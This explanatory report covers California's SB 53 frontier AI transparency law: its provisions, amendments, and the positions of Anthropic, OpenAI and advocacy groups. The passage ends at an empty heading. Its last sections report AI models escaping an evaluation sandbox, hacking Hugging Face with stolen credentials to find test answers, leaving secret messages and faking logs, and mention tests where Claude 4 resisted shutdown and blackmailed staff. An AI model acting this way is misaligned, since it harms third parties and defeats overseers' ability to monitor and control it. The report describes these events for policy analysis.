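# AI industry and advocacy positions on California's SB 53

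## What did SB 53 require, and who was on record for or against it?

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Companies that train such models must tell the public how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and leave their staff free to report safety concerns. Dozens of advocacy groups and several trade associations put their positions on the Legislature's record. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the only company building such models to do so.

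### From veto to signature

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, went a good deal further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the hearing of 11 September, summarises the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. It would also have created a state board to oversee the scheme and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it.

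In the message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Newsom also warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The governor then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, dated 17 June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, with more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents, stronger whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. It did not endorse any particular bill.

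In the spring of 2025, SB 53 contained only two provisions, both left over from SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. A Senate committee analysis from March, included in *SB 53* (2025), a page in the news organisation CalMatters' legislative database, listed twelve supporters and no opponents. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

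The version of SB 53 that companies argued over dates from July. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a 9 July press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, announced new duties for the largest developers and tied them to the Working Group's recommendations. A week later, when the bill already had opponents, the Assembly's privacy committee added more provisions. The staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), explains these additions, which included yearly independent audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats, and a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups.

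Wiener amended the bill twice in September. The second set of amendments, on 5 September, changed it so much that it had to go back to the privacy committee, which approved it 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the Assembly vote as 45–7 instead of the official 59–7, but staff printed it late on 12 September with a note that the roll call was not yet available.

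When Newsom signed the bill, his office described it as a response to the Working Group's report, a way to fill a gap left by the federal government, and a model for the nation (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### What the enacted text requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

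Nearly all of those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
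- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that is already public elsewhere does not count, and neither do lawful federal activity or a fall in share prices.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. California does not prescribe the thresholds or safeguards, but a company that departs from its own framework breaks the law, so a promise that used to be voluntary is now enforceable.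 The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of such assessments for models used internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns.

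Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. Their transparency reports need only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Frontier developers of every size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. They must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, and can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

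SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This protection also applies to a frontier developer's smaller models.

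Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which rises with severity up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking this penalty, though its employees can still sue over retaliation.

Under SB 53, OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does so, then counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules. This provision, which lawyers call deemed compliance, does not extend to the framework or the transparency report.

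### What Wiener gave up in September

The enacted law is weaker in several respects than the bill of mid-July. CalMatters reproduces the marked-up versions, which show what went and when.

| Subject | Text of 17 July | Enacted text | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | 2 September |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | 2 September |
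| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a serious risk | $1 million per violation | 5 September |
| Power to change the law's scope | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology | 5 September |
| Whistleblower cover | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for managing incident risk | 5 September |
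| Risk assessments on internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES | 5 September |

The definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state, also narrowed on 5 September. In July, it included any unauthorised access to a frontier developer's model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Under the enacted text, such access counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model no longer counts if it damages only property, and a developer no longer has to report that a model has crossed a danger threshold for the first time. One category still requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

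Some changes went against the companies. The July text placed no obligations on developers below the revenue threshold, but the 5 September text added a short transparency report and an incident-reporting duty for smaller frontier developers. Under the July text, an unknowing violation that created no serious risk carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it. The enacted text has no such grace period and sets a single maximum of $1 million, which is lower than the previous maximum for the worst violations but could in theory mean a higher fine for a careless one.

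Committee staff wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last round of changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither he nor Wiener told the committee which company or association had asked for which change.

### How an organisation gets on the record

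A California bill has a legislator as its author and may have sponsors, outside organisations that propose the bill and campaign for it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action. Other organisations can send the committee a letter stating their position, and staff then list them in the bill analysis. They can support the bill, oppose it, or "oppose unless amended", which means they will drop their opposition if the author makes the changes they name.

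At the hearing on 11 September, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two main witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each. Everyone else could give their name, organisation and position, and a representative of Anthropic did so to register the company's support.

Much of what companies do about a bill never appears in the register. A lobbyist can meet the bill's author and suggest wording without the client ever declaring support or opposition. A company can also leave the public argument to a trade association, whose letter states the association's position but does not show which members wanted it or whether any disagreed. A press statement may be blunter than either, but it is addressed to the public and does not change the register.

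Companies and advocacy groups write to the Legislature to seek votes or changes to a bill's text, and committee staff may quote their letters. The governor has no vote on a bill but can veto it, and so has a say in its wording while the bill's author is still negotiating. Once both houses have passed the final text, a letter to the governor can affect only the decision to sign or veto. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, addressed its letter to Newsom and does not appear in the Legislature's registers.

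### Who was on the registers

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 56 entries in support of SB 53. Three of these are Encode under slightly different names, so the list includes at most 54 separate organisations. The supporters include AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, the University of California and a few small technology companies. Anthropic is the only frontier model developer on the list.

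Five business or trade groups opposed the bill outright: the Business Software Association, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more opposed it unless amended: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet. The committee's lists do not include OpenAI, Meta, Google or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

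According to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener, "Why aren't the large platforms taking a position on this legislation?" Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them." Dixon pointed out that he had met with them. Wiener did not dispute this, but said only that the companies were not at the hearing and that the associations that had come acknowledged the work on the bill but still opposed it unless amended. Dixon later voted for the bill. The exchange suggests that companies with no recorded position may still have been interested in the bill, but it does not show what any of them said in private.

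Committee staff warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their registered positions after the previous week's amendments. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses published a different list, verified on 9 September, with 48 supporters and eight opponents. It omits Anthropic but includes the California Democratic Party and the philanthropic Omidyar Network. Senate staff also listed the four conditional opponents as simply opposed, and left out the Chamber of Progress even though they quoted its letter as the case against the bill.

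That letter was out of date by then, because the Chamber of Progress was attacking a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that had been in the spring version of the bill but was gone by July. The supporters' letter in the same analysis was also out of date, since the sponsors praised the Attorney General's power to redefine a large developer, a power that Wiener had removed on 5 September. Of the opponents' letters that staff quoted, only the joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet deals with the final text. It refers directly to the amendments of 5 September, so readers can compare its objections with the law that Newsom signed.

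## Why did Anthropic and the safety groups support the bill?

Anthropic supported SB 53 because it thought the bill would hold competitors to practices Anthropic had already adopted. Many of the advocacy groups believed that governments had left social media alone for too long, and they wanted California to start collecting information about AI earlier.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic (2025) announced its support on 8 September in a post called *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, three days after Wiener's last amendments and five days before the Legislature's final vote. It also sent legislators a nearly identical letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its September analysis.

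Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but it supported SB 53 because it did not expect Congress to agree on a standard before AI became much more powerful.

The company then praised Wiener for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given that earlier bill only lukewarm support, writing to Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). A year later, he told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings". It liked the bill's central idea but feared that a list of precise tests would be too rigid and soon go out of date.

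That description is slightly unfair to SB 1047. The committee's summary of the bill mentions no particular test, although the proposed state board would have issued guidance and set standards for auditors. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have banned the release of dangerous models, and SB 53 does not.

Anthropic also argued that the bill required little new. The company already published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models improve, and a system card describing each model's abilities and limits. It wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic's tests of Claude 4 had found worrying behaviour, such as resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees. He said the company had grown quickly and made a profit while doing this work. Other large companies could therefore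 afford to do it too.

Anthropic argued that California needed a law even if the leading companies were already doing all this, because competition might tempt them to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more powerful. A legal duty would remove the advantage of disclosing less. Anthropic gave no example of a company that had cut back, so this was a forecast. The argument is also stronger for disclosure than for safety, because SB 53 sets no minimum safeguards and a company can comply with a weak framework.

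In its post, Anthropic asked for three improvements. It accepted the threshold of 10^26 computing operations as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. Wiener had removed the Attorney General's power to do something similar three days earlier. Anthropic made none of these requests in its letter to the Legislature, as the committee printed it, and conceded only that no major bill is perfect.

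### The sponsors' argument

The bill's three sponsors relied heavily on the governor's own experts, which made sense given Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. In a letter quoted at length by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched SB 53 to four recommendations in the Working Group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025):

- The Working Group wanted more transparency about risks and how developers reduce them. SB 53 would make large developers write, publish and follow safety protocols.
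- It wanted the public to know about tests that developers and outsiders carry out before a model's release. Large developers would have to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.
- It recommended combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. The bill provided for both.
- It suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct even if that conduct breaks no law. The bill would protect those who report catastrophic risks.

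The sponsors also pointed out that AI developers themselves warn of serious risks, and that no law required these companies to tell the public how they manage those risks. Like Anthropic, the sponsors described the new duties as minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

At the hearing on 11 September, Encode's Adam Billen told the committee that many companies had publicly promised basic safety testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises. According to CalMatters' transcript, Billen had come to Sacramento a couple of weeks earlier with 20 high school and college students, who worried that AI was going the same way as unregulated social media.

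Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke only about CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Olle said that a few companies control most of the computing power that AI research needs, and compared Stanford's 300 specialised chips for training large models with Microsoft's 1.8 million. New York's equivalent, Empire AI, already had more than 200 researchers working on problems such as climate modelling and cancer diagnosis. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, called CalCompute the one piece of Wiener's work that everyone should agree on. SB 53 only creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, and only if the Legislature provides the money.

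### A coalition wider than AI safety

Support for SB 53 extended beyond people who worry about AI catastrophes. The Assembly's register lists AI safety groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, alongside the service workers' union SEIU California, a district council of ironworkers and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns on surveillance and transparency. Unions had a direct interest in one part of the bill, which reserves three of the consortium's 14 seats for labour organisations.

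Twenty-three groups wrote to Governor Newsom on 24 September, urging him to sign the bill. Encode (2025), one of the signatories, published the letter. Many of the others work on children's safety, mental health or privacy, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and the Public Interest Privacy Center. The groups argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new, and that the companies that profited from it were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They wrote that if similar rules had existed then, the whistleblowers Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could have warned policymakers years earlier.

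The comparison is a reasonable argument for early disclosure, but it doesn't fit SB 53 well. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover gradual harm to teenagers' mental health, and its new protection would not help an employee who reported such harm. A single child's death is clearly outside the definition too. Wiener came close to admitting this at the hearing. Asked about worst-case scenarios, he mentioned chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, then added that such cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

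### What the law added to voluntary practice

SB 53 added requirements even for companies that already had safety policies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that most frontier companies, though not Meta, had signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice. The code obliges them to develop safety frameworks and model cards, but not to publish them in full. SB 53 requires publication, although companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. Unlike a scaling policy or system card, it also requires them to report incidents to the state and to send it summaries of the risks of models they use internally.

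The other change is enforcement. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can monitor and enforce. A company can still rewrite its framework or abandon commitments in it if it publishes the new version and justifies the change. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement, quoted in Wu (2025), *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, that under the law commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

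### Supporters who regretted the final text

Several groups had supported an earlier, stronger version of the bill. They mainly objected that the September amendments gave the state few ways to check what companies told it and excluded most AI workers from the new whistleblower protection.

Removing the provision for independent audits weakened verification more than any other change to the bill. The Assembly's privacy committee had proposed the audits to carry out the Working Group's advice, with a late start to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. In September, the committee's staff acknowledged that the deleted provision had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that month that the state also has no power to read what companies redact from their frameworks. SB 1047 would have let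 the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

Critics were also alarmed that a company does not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which also supported SB 53, called the reporting gap a "huge, huge red flag" and said that New York's AI safety bill had closed it.

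Woodside defended the law as "evidence-generating policy", arguing that nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, so California should first gather information and use it to write better rules later. This is a good defence of the published frameworks and risk assessments. It is a weaker defence of the incident reports, because California will mainly receive reports of incidents in which people have already died or been injured, and so will learn little from near misses.

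SB 53 fines a developer up to $1 million for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements, or departing from its framework. It does not set a penalty for deaths or make the developer liable for them. The Public Press was therefore mistaken when it criticized the bill by dividing the maximum penalty by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life.

The narrower whistleblower protection upset the groups that had cared most about it. In a second San Francisco Public Press investigation in December, Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents tech whistleblowers, called the change "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 turned out to be the only AI safety law California ever passed, it was "nowhere near good enough". Committee staff had already pointed out that the final text does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, specialists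 who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise, saying that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, so the sponsors had looked for a balance between public safety and trade secrets. Wiener's spokesman said that Anthropic had given the senator's office "technical assistance" and that Wiener had also talked with TechNet, but the office would not say who had asked for which amendment.

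SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose a danger or a breach of the law if they have reasonable cause to believe it is real. Nobody has to have been hurt, and employees do not have to prove their predictions. The Public Press overstated the limits on this protection when it reported that the bill covers whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, apart from those who correctly predict a catastrophe. It seems to have applied the definition of a critical safety incident, which governs what companies must report, to what employees may disclose.

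The limit on who is covered is a more serious weakness. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but not contractors, and protects only reports of illegal conduct. An engineer outside the safety team seems to have some protection already for reporting a breach of SB 53, but has none for reporting a grave danger that breaks no law. Tech Policy Press also criticised the remedies as unclear and predicted long, expensive lawsuits over what a wronged employee can recover.

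### Was Anthropic seeking an advantage?

Other critics thought Anthropic was getting too much regulation, not too little. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be transparent about what they were building, 404 Media reported. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into strict rules that the company could meet easily and its competitors could not. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

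The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies below its revenue threshold and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal alternative. The Senate had rejected the ban 99–1.

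Amodei overstated the exemption, since smaller companies that train frontier models still have to publish basic facts and report incidents. But Sacks's claim about start-ups does not fit SB 53 either. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models, or trains small ones of its own, has no duties under the law. By the Public Press's count, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both thresholds in September 2025. Anthropic had helped draft the bill. Any advantage the law gave Anthropic was over large rivals that had disclosed less and so had more to change. That advantage was probably small, because the maximum fine is trivial for companies of this size.

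Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By then the argument covered more than disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes independent evaluation of advanced AI and government power to block dangerous deployments. That power could keep competitors out of the market, which SB 53 cannot do, so Sacks's objection has more force against this proposal, depending on which companies the rules would cover.

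### The first year

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). It was the first major developer to publish one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework explains how the company assesses the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

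Anthropic was an easy test for the law because it had been publishing a scaling policy since 2023. It kept that policy separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53, and revised it in February 2026. SB 53 binds a company to the framework, so a promise that appears only in the scaling policy may still be voluntary.

The most detailed review so far is *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Trust but Verify* called SB 53 "a critical first step" and noted that it had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Wiener had told the committee that California's example would send a loud signal around the country, and the supporters were right about this. But the bill's influence was not always in the direction they wanted. During the negotiations over New York's law, Governor Kathy Hochul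 proposed replacing the legislature's text with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. According to the Public Press, the New York bill's sponsors had to negotiate to keep its stronger provisions.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote mainly to guide the officials implementing the law, and they have a stake in it. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the Working Group and now works for Anthropic. Another has joined OES, and a member of the report's advisory group now works for OpenAI. Yet even these sympathetic reviewers want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Weaknesses in these areas were two of the critics' main complaints in September 2025.

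They also note that dangers that seemed hypothetical when the bill passed have become real. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, a developer might not have to report such an event if nobody was hurt, unless it met the law's test for deception by a model or caused catastrophic damage.

Other assessments in 2026 found similar gaps. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law "foundational but limited". *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) pointed out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. By October, California was again considering mandatory audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No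 pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

Supporters mainly predicted that compulsory reports would give lawmakers better evidence. This is harder to judge because OES and the Attorney General do not have to publish their first yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports until 1 January 2027.

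## What did OpenAI ask Newsom to do, and how did its position change?

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat AI developers as complying with California's rules if they had accepted certain European or federal rules. A year later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, after its models had broken into another company's computers.

### The letter of August 2025

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August, a month before the Legislature's final votes. Lehane never mentioned SB 53 by name, but the letter was about state rules for frontier models, which is what the bill contained. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to consider a developer compliant with its requirements if the developer did either of two things:

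- signed a parallel set of rules such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act;
- made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for risks to national security.

OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

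Lehane's main argument was that the EU code already had requirements similar to many California was considering, so separate state rules would be duplicative and inconsistent. In a summary of the letter published the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. Duplication and inconsistency are reasonable worries about state laws in general, but SB 53 was unlikely to conflict with the code. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for what companies disclosed, so a developer could have written one framework that satisfied both California and the EU.

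Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies could run tests that a state could not, especially those that need secret information or national security expertise. But SB 53 did not require California to test models. The July version included audits, but outside auditors would have done them.

In the letter, OpenAI urged California to protect small developers from liability and from compliance costs that larger companies could bear more easily. The bill had already largely addressed these concerns, because it had a revenue threshold and did not make anyone liable for harm caused by a model.

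Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their US competitors. The size of that benefit depends on how much the rules cost, and Lehane gave no estimate. OpenAI had also just volunteered to follow the EU code, which Chinese companies were free not to sign.

Finally, Lehane warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that makes public agencies review the environmental effects of projects before approving them. OpenAI said the law had made housing dramatically harder to build because lawmakers had not understood its broader effects. The comparison works as a warning about unintended consequences, but it is a poor description of SB 53, because the bill did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

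### What the proposal would have replaced

Taken literally, Lehane's request would have covered everything SB 53 required, including whistleblower protections, because he did not limit it to particular duties. The table compares those duties with the EU code and with a voluntary testing agreement like the one OpenAI had with CAISI.

| SB 53 provision | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|
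| Published framework | Partly: the developer must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | No |
| Transparency report | Partly: a detailed report on each model goes to the AI Office, with the same limited duty to publish a summary | No: CAISI may test the model, but the developer need not publish a report |
| Incident reports to the state | No: reports go to European authorities | No |
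| Whistleblower protection | Partly: the code treats not retaliating as a sign of a healthy safety culture, but gives employees no right to sue in California | No |
| Penalties | Not for California: the EU can fine developers under the AI Act from August 2026 | No: the agreement is voluntary |

The proposal's biggest weakness was that a company only had to sign the code, not follow it. If a signatory had broken its promises, the EU might not have acted, and California could not have intervened. A company could also have followed the code for the models it sold in Europe and offered Californians different ones.

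The federal route was weaker still, because CAISI is not a regulator and a developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement or ignore the test results. Lehane also set no minimum terms for an agreement, so a narrow research partnership might have exempted a company from every duty in the bill.

OpenAI nevertheless had a serious case. The EU code is more demanding than SB 53 in some ways. Its reporting provisions cover serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, and the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost a large developer far more than California's $1 million. CAISI's staff can test models themselves, whereas California mostly relies on what developers write. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want states to collect more information but agree with OpenAI that states often lack the resources and expertise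 to handle national security questions.

These are good reasons to avoid making companies do the same work twice, but not to drop the state's requirements in return for a signature. They would have justified accepting a European report in place of a Californian one, provided the company published it and California could punish false statements.

### The narrower version that California enacted

SB 53's own deemed-compliance clause is much narrower. It applies only to incident reporting and only to federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that OES has designated. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California.

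A developer that chooses this route counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates California law. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

This removes most of the problems with Lehane's proposal. It leaves out the EU code and private agreements with federal agencies, and it keeps the duty to publish a framework. It is still quite flexible because a guidance document need not be binding under federal law. For example, CAISI could write voluntary reporting guidelines, and a developer that chose to follow them would then have to do so under California law.

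It is unclear whether OpenAI influenced this clause, which covers only one part of the law. OpenAI had asked for a way around the whole law, but it still welcomed the clause. When Newsom signed the bill, an OpenAI spokesperson said that, "if implemented correctly", it would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### The subpoena to Encode

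In August 2025, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. In October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had demanded private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics while the bill was still under negotiation.

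Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case and that this raised questions about who was funding Encode. That explains why OpenAI would ask about money and contacts with Musk, but it is a less convincing reason to ask what Encode had told legislators about an AI safety bill.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested SB 53's reporting rules. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software.

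KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might have the answers to their test, and broke into it, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

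Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

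Arnold and Llerena had examined the law's definition more closely in July. Since the hack had caused no injuries or catastrophic damage, it could count only as the kind of incident in which a model deceives its developer. That category has three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
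- It must do so outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. This was probably true, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills inside a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad.
- The incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

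Evidence on the first condition then became stronger. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. It is now hard to argue that there was no deception, but the third condition could still exclude the incident.

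Even a compulsory report might have given the state little information, because OES has to ask only for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. METR's investigation was far more informative, but OpenAI set its scope. The investigators looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

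Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Newsom's office answered critics of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated".

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

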